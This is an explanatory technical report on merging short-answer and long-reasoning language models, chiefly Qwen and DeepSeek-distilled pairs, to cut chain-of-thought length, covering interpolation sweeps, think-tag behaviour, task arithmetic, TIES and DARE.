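# Merging instruct and long-reasoning language models to shorten chain-of-thought

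## Long reasoning, short reasoning and what merging does

Long-to-short merging is a way to make a language model reason in fewer words without training it again. It combines the weights, or internal numbers, of two related models into a single new model. One of the two writes pages of reasoning before it answers, and the other answers more or less directly. When this goes well, the new model keeps most of the long-reasoning model's accuracy and writes much less. The method needs both sets of weights, so researchers outside the big laboratories use openly published models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen family and the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on top of it.

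A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. Once a model has written "17 × 6 = 102", it can therefore use the 102 in later steps. A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" is enough to make an ordinary model write a few such steps. Long-reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 is the best-known early example, write much longer chains without being prompted to, including false starts, second attempts and checks.

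*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how that length can arise. DeepSeek-AI applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model: the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was between two markers, the think tags. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew steadily longer, and words like "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The reward did not depend on length, so a correct answer after 10,000 tokens earned as much as one after 500.

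Two of the main papers on merging such models have a first author named Wu, so this report names them by affiliation. *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), from Huawei, is the Huawei study. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University, is the Hong Kong study. The Huawei study describes a short-reasoning model as turning a question X into an answer A, and a long-reasoning model as turning X into thinking T followed by A. The distinction is less clear in practice, because short-reasoning models also write out steps, and on hard mathematics they can write a great many, though without the think tags.

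Longer responses cost more because hosting companies charge by the token. SiliconFlow's price page, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B*, lists a small reasoning model at $0.05 per million tokens. That price is low, but a response eight times as long still costs eight times as much to generate. Longer responses also take more time, since the model generates tokens one after another and the user waits for the last of them. For its 4-billion-weight Thinking model, Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most queries and 81,920 for competition problems. The delay in seconds depends on the hardware and the software that runs the model, so most papers count tokens instead, as Zhu and Li (2025) point out in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*.

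Some of those tokens don't help, a problem usually called *overthinking*. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days Later"?* (2025) defines it as thought tokens that bring little or no gain in performance. In the standard example, from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked the long-reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview to add 2 and 3. The response reached 5 after 39 tokens, only 4.3% of its total length. It continued to 901 tokens with twelve more solutions, including a check by subtraction and conversions to binary and Roman numerals.

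A sum like that is an extreme case, so Chen and colleagues also looked at three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained the correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time, and that solution generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. The models produced more repeat solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. These figures rely on hindsight, though, because nobody knows in advance which answers will be right. In the remaining cases, a later attempt corrected a wrong first one, so a method that removed all checking would lose accuracy on the problems people use these models for.

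### Mixing two sets of weights

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers, each containing several matrices, or rectangular grids of weights. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, for instance, has 36 layers and 4.0 billion weights. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each token's representation separately.

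Two models with the same architecture have weight matrices of the same shapes in the same places. Each weight in one model, such as the one in row 5, column 7 of a matrix in layer 12, has an exact counterpart in the other, so a short program can combine the models weight by weight. The merged model may not work, but it is much more likely to if both models were trained from the same base model, because counterpart weights then probably still do the same job.

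The simplest combination is *interpolation*:

merged weight = λ × (long-reasoning weight) + (1 − λ) × (short-reasoning weight)

The mixing weight λ is the long-reasoning model's share in the merge. At 0 the merge is the short-reasoning model, at 1 it is the long-reasoning model, and at 0.5 it is a plain average of the two. The Kimi k1.5 paper uses the plain average.

Other methods start from a third model, the *reference model*, usually the common ancestor. Subtracting the reference model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model gives the fine-tuned model's *task vector*, a record of how far and in which direction training moved each weight. With two invented weights the arithmetic looks like this:

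| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Short-reasoning model | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Long-reasoning model | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Task vector of the short-reasoning model | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Task vector of the long-reasoning model | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.15 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.0 |

The last row can also be computed from the task vectors. Adding 0.8 times the long-reasoning task vector and 0.2 times the short-reasoning one to the reference model again gives 0.88 and 0.0. The Hong Kong study shows that this holds for any reference model. The two multipliers add up to 1, so the reference cancels out, and interpolation doesn't require knowing the ancestor. If the multipliers don't add up to 1, the result depends on the reference. Adding both task vectors at full strength gives 1.0 and 0.2 here, which puts the second weight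 outside the range between the two parents.

Averaging two models' weights does not average their outputs, even in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. For an input of 1, the short-reasoning model outputs −0.48 and the long-reasoning model outputs 0.08, which average to −0.20. The model with averaged weights outputs −0.15. Real models have dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, so λ alone is not enough to predict how a merged model will behave. The merged model has as many weights as either parent and uses the same compute per token, so any saving has to come from writing fewer tokens.

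### The model pairs and the tests

Most of the evidence comes from two families of model pairs. DeepSeek made the long-reasoning models in the first family by distillation, training small models to imitate the output of a large one. *DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning existing models for two to three passes over about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions from an intermediate version of R1, filtered to keep only correct ones. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The average example was 5,355 tokens long, so the small models learned to write long outputs by imitation.

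DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (7B stands for 7 billion weights) by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the 1.5B version by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The 14B and 32B versions began as the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of those sizes. The Huawei study merges the 7B model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the two models differ only by DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

The second family is Qwen3. The original Qwen3-4B was a hybrid that could answer with or without a thinking stage. Qwen later replaced it with two specialists, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for direct answers and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 for long reasoning, and also released a larger pair under the name Qwen3-30B-A3B. How Qwen trained them is mostly unknown. In its model card for the 4B Thinking model, Qwen describes the training only as "Pretraining & Post-training". The Hong Kong study compared the weights and found the two 4B specialists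 closer to each other than either is to the hybrid or to the pretrained base model. A shared checkpoint from late in training would explain this, but Qwen has not published one.

Five tests come up again and again:

- GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems, which a middle-school student should be able to solve.
- MATH500 has 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5.
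- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each year's edition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.
- IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as a limit on length.
- GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields.

The table below gives the parent models' scores before merging. The first two rows are from the Huawei study and the other three are from the Hong Kong study, which averaged scores over 64 attempts per question on AIME and 8 on the other tests.

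| Test | Pair | Short-reasoning model | Long-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9%, 130 tokens | 89.3%, 1,062 tokens |
| MATH500 | same | 52.2%, 526 tokens | 87.4%, 2,826 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 | 46.6%, 15,097 tokens | 80.4%, 22,813 tokens |
| IFEval | same | 83.5%, 1,174 tokens | 86.6%, 2,091 tokens |
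| GPQA-Diamond | same | 41.3%, 570 tokens | 65.8%, 9,114 tokens |

On GSM8K, the long-reasoning model writes eight times as much for a gain of only 0.4 points, so nearly all the extra text is wasted. On MATH500, five times as much text comes with a gain of 35 points. Probably not all of that gain is due to length, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a pretrained model and the Huawei researchers had to put worked examples in its prompt, so almost any decent fine-tuning might have helped it. The "short-reasoning" label can also mislead. On AIME, the Qwen3 model with that label writes some 15,000 tokens per problem without ever producing a closing think tag. A merge therefore has much less text to save there than on GPQA-Diamond, where the long-reasoning model's responses are sixteen times as long as the short-reasoning model's.

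### Other ways to shorten reasoning

There are several other ways to shorten a model's reasoning. The easiest is a prompt such as "Use at most k tokens", but the Huawei study describes prompting as unstable because the effect varies with the model and the wording. Developers can also fine-tune a model on short answers. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on trimmed versions of its own responses and cut its output on MATH500 by 48.6% while keeping its accuracy. Reinforcement learning can add the length penalty that DeepSeek's reward lacked, so that a short correct answer earns a higher reward than a long correct one. Early stopping interrupts the reasoning partway without changing the weights. *Don't Overthink It*, a survey of the field by Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), describes one version in which a program detects a word like "wait", has the model give a provisional answer, and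 ends the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both need a training run, and often a collection of matched long and short answers. Merging needs neither in its simplest form, and Zhu and Li class it as training-free, alongside prompting and changes to how the model generates text.

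## Averaging two models and choosing the mixing weight

In January 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a technical report on its reasoning model of that name. A few paragraphs of it deal with what the team calls long2short, the problem of getting a good short-answering model out of a long-reasoning one. The team tried four methods. The simplest was a plain average of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model. The other three all involve training:

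- In shortest rejection sampling, the model answers the same question eight times, and the team fine-tunes on the shortest correct answer.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one to prefer and one to avoid. The team preferred the shortest correct response. The responses to avoid were longer ones, some of them wrong and some correct but 1.5 times as long.
- Long2short reinforcement learning adds a score for length to the reward. Among several responses to one question, the shortest gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5, with the others in between. A wrong response can lose points for being long but never gains any for being short. The team also cut the maximum response length sharply.

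Reinforcement learning gave the best results. The model trained with it scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs, using 3,272 tokens per response. The team's model with the shortest responses scored 88.2% on MATH500 with about as many tokens as ordinary short-answering models. The results section gives no numbers for other long2short results. The merged model is a single point in each of two scatter plots, and the team's only comment on it is that reinforcement learning used tokens more efficiently than merging or DPO. Rejection sampling appears in the plots only as an extra step after merging, so they don't show how it would have performed alone.

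*Kimi k1.5* gives no parameter count, describes the short-reasoning parent only as "a shorter model", and releases no weights. It also doesn't make clear which model was the long-reasoning parent. The headline Kimi k1.5 model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, but the accuracy axis of the long2short plot has no mark above 60, so the model in the comparison was probably a weaker version. The paper describes no mixing weight other than 0.5. The result is an early sign that plain averaging works on a commercial model, but it gives little help in choosing λ.

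### The sweep on Qwen3-4B

The Hong Kong study, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, treats Kimi's average as one setting of the mixing weight and tests others. The researchers merged the two Qwen3-4B specialists at a range of weights and ran every merge on AIME 2025, IFEval and GPQA-Diamond, with as many attempts per question as for the parents (64 on AIME, 8 on the others). Their slides give token caps of 80,000 on AIME and 64,000 on the others, far above every average response length in this sweep.

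They report two kinds of accuracy. Mean@k is the share of all attempts that are correct, which estimates how often a user who asks once gets a right answer. Pass@k estimates how often at least one attempt in k is right. For a question with n recorded attempts, c of them correct, the formula is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. Suppose a model solves a problem in 16 of 64 attempts. That problem contributes 25% to Mean@64, 91% to Pass@8 and 100% to Pass@64. On AIME, then, Pass@64 is simply the share of the 30 problems that the model solved at least once, and a score of 90.0% means 27 problems.

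These are the results. The accuracy columns other than Pass@64 are Mean@k, and the think-tag rate is the one on AIME.

| λ | AIME accuracy | AIME Pass@64 | AIME tokens | Think-tag rate | IFEval accuracy | IFEval tokens | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (short-reasoning) | 46.6 | 76.7 | 15,097 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 41.3 | 570 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 86.7 | 16,794 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 48.9 | 1,107 |
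| 0.4 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 12,448 | 1.4 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 61.3 | 5,634 |
| 0.45 | 58.5 | 93.3 | 11,290 | 14.4 | 62.6 | 5,623 | 62.8 | 7,227 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 11,189 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 64.5 | 7,548 |
| 0.55 | 67.6 | 90.0 | 11,634 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 1,602 | 65.1 | 8,284 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 90.0 | 12,681 | 100.0 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 66.2 | 8,769 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 93.3 | 17,574 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 66.2 | 8,427 |
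| 1 (long-reasoning) | 80.4 | 90.0 | 22,813 | 99.9 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 65.8 | 9,114 |

The Hong Kong researchers divide the sweep into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, the merged model almost never writes a closing think tag. Its accuracy on AIME grows slowly, but the number of problems it solves at least once rises from 23 to 27, as many as the long-reasoning model solves. By λ = 0.4, the merged model can solve nearly every problem that the long-reasoning model can, but it succeeds in only 56% of attempts, compared with 80% for the long-reasoning model.

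As the mixing weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the think-tag rate jumps from almost zero to 100%. AIME accuracy rises by 15 points over the same range, while Pass@64 hardly changes, so nearly all of the gain is in reliability. Anyone who uses the model's first answer needs that reliability. For someone who can run dozens of attempts and check them automatically, the merge at 0.45 is as good as any in the table. It solves 28 problems and uses about half as many tokens per attempt as the long-reasoning model.

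Above 0.6, every response contains the tag, and responses keep getting longer. The study describes the accuracy changes in this range as slight and interprets them as evidence of overthinking. This description fits GPQA-Diamond, IFEval, and AIME from 0.8 to 1, but AIME accuracy rises by 9.5 points between 0.6 and 0.8. A good part of the extra text in that range seems to be useful on hard mathematics.

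### Why length falls before it rises

Increasing λ does not always produce more reasoning. Token counts mostly rise with λ on GPQA-Diamond, but on AIME they fall by a third between λ = 0.2 and 0.5, then double.

The rise from 12,681 to 22,813 tokens must come from longer thinking within each response, because from 0.6 upwards every response already includes an explicit thinking stage. The Hong Kong study doesn't explain the fall. One plausible cause is that, near the short-reasoning end, a minority of responses keep going without reaching an answer. If one response in ten ran to the 80,000-token cap, those responses alone would contribute 8,000 tokens to the average. Mixing in more of the long-reasoning model might then shorten the average by helping the model finish.

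A second team's results with the same pair of models give some support for this. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAMI, which picks λ separately for each question, and also tests several fixed mixes for comparison. The team's short-reasoning model scored 49.2% on AIME 2025, close to the 46.6% in the Hong Kong sweep, but averaged 8,384 tokens instead of 15,097. A lower token cap would produce that combination, because it would cut off the runaway responses without affecting the correct ones. Their results show no dip, with tokens on AIME 2025 rising at every step, from 8,384 to 9,280, 10,533, 16,086 and 21,340. This explanation is a guess, since different sampling settings may account for part of the gap, but it suggests that the fall in the Hong Kong table depends on how the test was run as well as on λ.

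IFEval has a different problem. Accuracy drops from 83.5% to 62.6% at λ = 0.45, is still only 68.8% at a plain average, and recovers to 85.9% by 0.6. The Hong Kong researchers point out that some IFEval prompts limit the length of the answer, and merges in this range write too much. In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether the model considers itself smart and tells it to reply with one of three fixed phrases. The short-reasoning parent replies with only the phrase. The merge at λ = 0.4 first writes a long paragraph about what the user might want, then produces the marker that normally opens a tool call where the closing think tag belongs, and then gives the correct phrase.

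The merged model already produces long reasoning but does not yet close it properly. A scoring program usually discards everything before the closing tag and checks the rest. Without the tag, it treats the entire output as the answer, which then fails to match any of the three fixed phrases.

A rough calculation is consistent with this account. If responses with a tag pass 86% of the time, as they do at λ = 0.6, then responses without one must pass about 70% of the time at λ = 0.4, 57% at 0.45 and 29% at 0.5. We would expect this decline if a growing share of the untagged responses contained stray reasoning. The missing tag does no visible harm on GPQA-Diamond, where the scorer only needs to find the letter of the chosen option, and accuracy rises by 20 points between λ = 0 and 0.4.

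The same example shows a weakness in the think-tag rate as a measure. The Hong Kong study takes a rate near zero to mean that the model answers directly. But at λ = 0.4 the merge writes ten times as much on GPQA-Diamond as the short-reasoning parent, with a tag in only 4% of responses. Much of that text is presumably reasoning. A low rate can therefore also mean that the model reasons at length but fails to mark where the reasoning ends, which is a problem for a user who sees the raw output.

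### Choosing λ from the table

On AIME, a mixing weight of 0.8 is an easy choice over 1, which is the long-reasoning model alone. At 0.8 the merged model scores 80.5% with 17,574 tokens, while the long-reasoning model scores 80.4% with 22,813. The merged model therefore uses 23% fewer tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. The 0.1-point difference in accuracy is within noise, since re-running the same 1,920 attempts could move either score by nearly a point.

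Going down to 0.6 saves 44% of the tokens but brings accuracy down to 71.0%. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a wrong answer costs. Dividing tokens by accuracy gives the number of tokens per correct answer:

| λ | Tokens per correct answer, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32,400 |
| 0.55 | 17,200 |
| 0.6 | 17,900 |
| 0.8 | 21,800 |
| 1 | 28,400 |

By this measure, a mix of 0.55 is the most efficient and the "short-reasoning" parent is the least efficient. But the measure leaves out the harm from wrong answers, which is reasonable only if a program can detect and discard them. For a student or an engineer who acts on the first answer, an error rate of 32% instead of 20% is likely to matter more than the difference in tokens.

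The choice is easier on the other two tests. On IFEval, λ = 0.8 saves 26% of the tokens and λ = 0.6 saves 31%, both with accuracy within a point of the long-reasoning model. On GPQA-Diamond, λ = 0.8 saves only 8%. A user who cared only about science questions could lower λ to 0.5 and save 17% with a loss of 1.3 points, but the model would then close its thinking in only two out of three responses. For mixed use, 0.8 is the obvious choice from this table because it matches or slightly beats the long-reasoning model on all three tests while using fewer tokens.

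The choice of partner model matters even when the long-reasoning model has a weight of 0.8. The Hong Kong researchers tested this by replacing the Instruct model in the remaining 20%. With the pretrained base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME accuracy fell to 67.7%, and responses were slightly longer than with the Instruct model. Pass@64 stayed at 93.3%, so the failure was almost entirely one of reliability. The older hybrid Qwen3-4B did better than the base model, with 81.9% on AIME, but the merge needed 19,963 tokens.

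Sampling settings mattered much less. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and two settings control the random choice among them. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 for the Thinking model, and a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.8 for the Instruct model. The Hong Kong researchers tried twelve combinations in that range on the merge at λ = 0.4. IFEval accuracy stayed between 69.7% and 71.3%, and GPQA-Diamond accuracy between 60.9% and 62.7%. The Thinking model's settings beat the Instruct model's by 0.2 and 0.4 points, differences too small to be meaningful, but they are a sensible default. The test covers only one mixing weight and leaves out AIME, where responses are long and a bad random choice has more chances to cause an error.

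### Does λ work as a smooth dial?

Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that raising the interpolation weight λ from 0 to 0.9 increases accuracy smoothly and length predictably, and that this makes λ usable as a control for the depth of reasoning. Their results with fixed mixes partly support this. They tested two model pairs, with eight attempts per question on AIME and two on MATH500. Each cell below gives accuracy and average tokens.

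| Pair and test | λ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 49.2, 8,384 | 51.7, 9,280 | 65.8, 10,533 | 75.0, 16,086 | 71.7, 21,340 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, MATH500 | 52.0, 1,268 | 76.8, 1,501 | 83.6, 2,338 | 88.2, 3,243 | 86.0, 5,881 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME 2024 | 20.0, 1,470 | 23.3, 3,459 | 20.0, 15,330 | 36.7, 18,693 | 43.3, 17,887 |

In the first two rows, the mixing weight seems to give gradual control, at least up to 0.7, but in the third it doesn't. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 there makes responses more than four times as long, while accuracy falls from 23.3% to 20.0%. That drop is only 8 attempts out of 240 and could easily be chance, but the increase in length is far too large to be. At 0.7, the merged model's responses are longer than the long-reasoning model's, and its accuracy is still lower. The short-reasoning model in this pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solves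 only one in five AIME 2024 problems.

Yang and colleagues back their claim with a theorem that makes two assumptions. The first is that the long-reasoning model is at least as likely as the short-reasoning one to solve any given question. The second is that the merged model's chance of success stays close to a straight line between its parents' chances, meaning that the deviation from the line never changes faster than a certain rate as λ varies. If that rate is smaller than the average gap between the parents' chances of success, accuracy always rises with λ.

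The theorem is correct, but its second assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and only measurement can show whether a given pair of models satisfies that assumption. The IFEval results in the Hong Kong sweep violate it. The parents' scores there are 3.1 points apart, so the assumption would allow the deviation to change by less than 3.1 points over the whole range of λ, but accuracy falls by 7.6 points between 0.4 and 0.45. The text tests in the DAMI paper are all mathematics, where a missing tag has little effect on the score, so they would not have shown such a drop.

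Their other argument is that the network's internal state changes smoothly with λ. For 50 MATH500 problems, they recorded the internal representation at the think token under different mixes, and the main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.974 with λ. The internal state may well change smoothly, but that may not help much, because a smooth internal change can still change the output abruptly. At the end of a line of reasoning, the model may output the closing think tag or another token, such as the tool-call marker in the IFEval example. A small shift in λ may be enough to change which token it outputs, and that affects everything after it, including whether the scorer accepts the answer.

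The two papers agree more than their wording suggests. On mathematics with the Qwen3-4B pair, both find that accuracy improves with λ up to about 0.7 or 0.8, then levels off or dips. The Hong Kong paper's description in stages is safer to rely on for anything that depends on format. Weaker pairs may show no reliable pattern.

### Larger models and a different family

The Hong Kong researchers repeated the sweep on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. The same stages appeared later in the sweep, and explicit thinking jumped between mixing weights of 0.5 and 0.8.

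| λ | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | Think-tag rate on AIME | IFEval accuracy | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 7,694 | 0.0 | 83.4 | 55.7 | 1,813 |
| 0.5 | 73.6 | 11,294 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 69.8 | 6,402 |
| 0.6 | 75.3 | 12,650 | 48.1 | 78.8 | 70.3 | 7,502 |
| 0.8 | 83.9 | 16,518 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 69.8 | 6,882 |
| 0.9 | 86.0 | 17,703 | 100.0 | 86.8 | 69.4 | 7,090 |
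| 1 | 85.0 | 19,227 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 69.1 | 7,291 |

The best mixes are now between 0.8 and 0.95, and they shorten responses less. At 0.9 the merge uses 8% fewer AIME tokens than the long-reasoning model, and at 0.8 it uses 14% fewer but scores about one point lower. On IFEval the long-reasoning model averages only 1,224 tokens, and none of the good merges is shorter. IFEval accuracy still dips in the middle, but the dip is at 0.6 and is less than five points. AIME length rises without first falling noticeably. The short-reasoning parent here writes half as much on AIME as its 4B counterpart, so it may have had few runaway responses to remove.

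The result shows that a mixing weight tuned on one pair doesn't carry over to another. A user who copied λ = 0.6 from the small model to the large one would get a merge in the middle of the jump, with half of its AIME responses missing the tag. The study suggests that larger models may need a larger share of the long-reasoning parent, but two pairs can't settle that, especially since the 30B pair differs from the 4B pair in architecture as well as size, and possibly in training.

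The third pair comes from Meta's Llama family: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. According to the slides, the distilled model was used because Meta had no long-reasoning version of its own. The Hong Kong researchers report the same three stages, with the jump between λ = 0.4 and 0.8, and warn that the stable range of λ may vary between architectures. They give only plots for this pair, on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The token axes of those plots go up to 80,000 and 60,000, close to or at the caps of 64,000 and 80,000 respectively for GPQA-Diamond and AIME. At one or more mixing weights, the typical response probably continued until it reached the cap. The three stages may be real on Llama, but some mixing weights seem to be poor choices.

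### A procedure for picking λ

Making a merge takes little effort compared with testing it. One AIME run with the Hong Kong setup, 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, generates about 34 million tokens at λ = 0.8. At SiliconFlow's price for a 7B model, the run costs less than two dollars, so a proper sweep is affordable for small models. Working in the following order keeps the number of runs low.

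1. Run both parents first, on questions like the ones the model will have to answer, with the same token cap and with the long-reasoning model's sampling settings. If the long-reasoning parent is barely better, use the short one and stop there. If it is barely longer, there is nothing for a merge to save.
2. Test λ = 0.8. It was at or near the best mix on both Qwen3 pairs. For a larger model, test 0.9 as well.
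3. If accuracy holds at 0.8, try 0.7 and then 0.6. If it doesn't, go up to 0.9 and 0.95.
4. Once one value is acceptable and the next one down is not, try the midpoint between them.
5. Stop when the two are 0.05 apart, or when the difference between them is smaller than the sampling error.

For each run, it helps to log the average accuracy over all attempts, the average and median number of tokens, the think-tag rate, and the share of responses that hit the cap. Runaway responses raise the average token count but barely change the median, so comparing the two helps expose them. It is also useful to report the figures separately for each kind of task, because an overall average can hide a collapse like the one on IFEval. Reading a dozen raw responses at every λ helps catch problems that accuracy scores don't show, such as stray tool-call markers.

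A think-tag rate clearly below that of the long-reasoning parent is a reason to reject a mix, even if its accuracy looks fine. In both Qwen3 sweeps, every merge with a think-tag rate between about 5% and 90% on IFEval scored worse on that benchmark than either parent. This rules out the plain average for the 4B pair and means the useful search range usually starts at a mixing weight of around 0.6.

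The sampling error of an accuracy p measured over n total attempts is at most about √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, that is 0.9 points for 64 attempts at each of 30 problems and 2.6 points for 8 attempts at each. With 8 attempts per problem, a search on AIME can't distinguish λ = 0.75 from λ = 0.8 unless their accuracies differ by several points. More attempts reduce only the error on those 30 problems, and a different set of problems could shift the result further. It is therefore a good idea to choose λ on one set of questions and confirm the choice on another.

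## Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Interpolation moves every weight the same fraction of the way from one parent to the other. Several other merging methods are more selective, and some can move weights beyond both parents. Researchers designed them to combine models fine-tuned for different tasks, such as mathematics and programming, into one model that does both. The Huawei study applied them to long and short reasoning, on the view that quick and slow thinking are also abilities that models learn in separate training runs.

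### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) presents adding and subtracting task vectors as a general way to edit a model. Adding the vectors of several specialised models to the reference model gives a single model that performs well on all their tasks. Subtracting a vector can remove a behaviour, such as writing toxic text, and leave other abilities intact. Merging takes three steps:

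1. Compute each fine-tuned model's task vector.
2. Add the task vectors together.
3. Multiply the sum by a scaling factor α and add the result to the reference model.

For two fine-tuned models, the formula is

merged = reference + α × (task vector 1 + task vector 2)

Setting α to 0.5 gives the plain average. A smaller α keeps the merged model closer to the reference, and a larger one moves it past the average, away from the reference. At α = 0.7, the merged weights are 0.7 times the sum of the two fine-tuned models' weights, minus 0.4 times the reference weights. A common variant gives each task vector its own factor, and interpolation is the special case in which the factors add to 1.

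### TIES

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways adding task vectors loses information. Fine-tuning changes many weights that hardly affect performance, and when models are averaged, these changes dilute the important ones from the other model. Two models may also have changed the same weight in opposite directions, so that the changes partly cancel. The researchers kept only the largest 20% of the changes in each of eleven task-specific models and reset the remaining weights to their reference values. The models performed about as well as before.

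The name TIES is short for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the method follows that order:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the trimmed entries from all the models. The sign of the sum is the direction in which the models moved that weight further in total.
3. Merge: for each weight, average the non-zero entries that have the elected sign and ignore the others.
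4. Multiply the result by a scaling factor α and add it to the reference model.

Here is the procedure on two invented task vectors with four weights each, keeping the top half of each vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Task vector B | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| A after trimming | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B after trimming | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
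| Elected sign | − | + | + | none |
| TIES result | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Plain average | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The first weight changed a lot in both models, but the plain average leaves it almost where it started. TIES keeps all of B's change and discards A's, so the merged model loses whatever A's change contributed. On the second weight, trimming removes A's small change, so B's larger one is kept at full size.

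Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping the top 20% and setting α to 1 when there is no validation data. For task arithmetic in the same situation, they use a recommended value of 0.4.

### DARE

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", does not combine models by itself. It thins out each task vector before another method does the merging. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, give these steps:

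1. Choose a drop rate p. Set each entry of the task vector to zero with probability p, at random.
2. Divide the entries that remain by 1 − p.
3. Merge the thinned vectors by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES or another method.

With p = 0.5, the vector (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0) might become (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) in one draw and (0, −0.2, 0, 0) in another. Dividing by 1 − p keeps each change the same on average, because an entry δ becomes 0 with probability p and δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p:

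p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

A language model mostly computes weighted sums over many inputs, so the expected result of each sum stays the same too. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the weight changes from fine-tuning, and sometimes 99%, with little loss in performance. Larger models tolerated higher drop rates. Without the rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% made the models noticeably worse.

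DARE preserves each change on average, but any single draw contains random error. For a change δ and drop rate p, the standard deviation of this error is |δ| × √(p/(1 − p)), or 0.65 times the size of the change at p = 0.3 and three times its size at p = 0.9. Even the larger error is small if the changes are tiny, and in the fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues examined, they usually stayed within 0.002. After continued pretraining, changes could reach about 0.03, and DARE stopped working.

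### The Huawei study's results at 7B

The Huawei researchers merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and tested the merged models on six math benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500, AIME 2024, Minerva Math (272 problems), OlympiadBench (675) and College Math (2,818). They capped long-reasoning models at 10,240 tokens, which was probably too low for AIME, where the long-reasoning parent averaged 8,675 tokens.

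To compare merging with training, the researchers also fine-tuned the long-reasoning model with DPO on s1K, a dataset that pairs each question with a short and a long answer, with the short answer as the preferred one. The training run was light, using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, and a maximum length of 4,096 tokens. The researchers reported the best of several saved versions, which may slightly inflate the DPO result.

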